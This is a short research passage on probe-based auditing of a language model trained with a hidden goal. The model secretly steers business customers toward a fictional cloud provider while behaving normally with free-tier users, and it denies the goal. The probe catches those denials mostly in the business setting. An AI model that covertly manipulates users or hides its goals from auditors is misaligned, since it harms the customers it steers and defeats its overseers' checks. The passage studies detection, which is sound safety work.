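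When a behaviour is dormant, a negative probe result can be no evidence that it is absent. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an extra model that secretly steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs but behaves normally with users on the free tier. At a 2% false-positive rate, their probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal when the system prompt identified a business customer, but only 2% when it identified a free user. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in the free-user setting. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user could not use this probe to distinguish it from a model without the goal.
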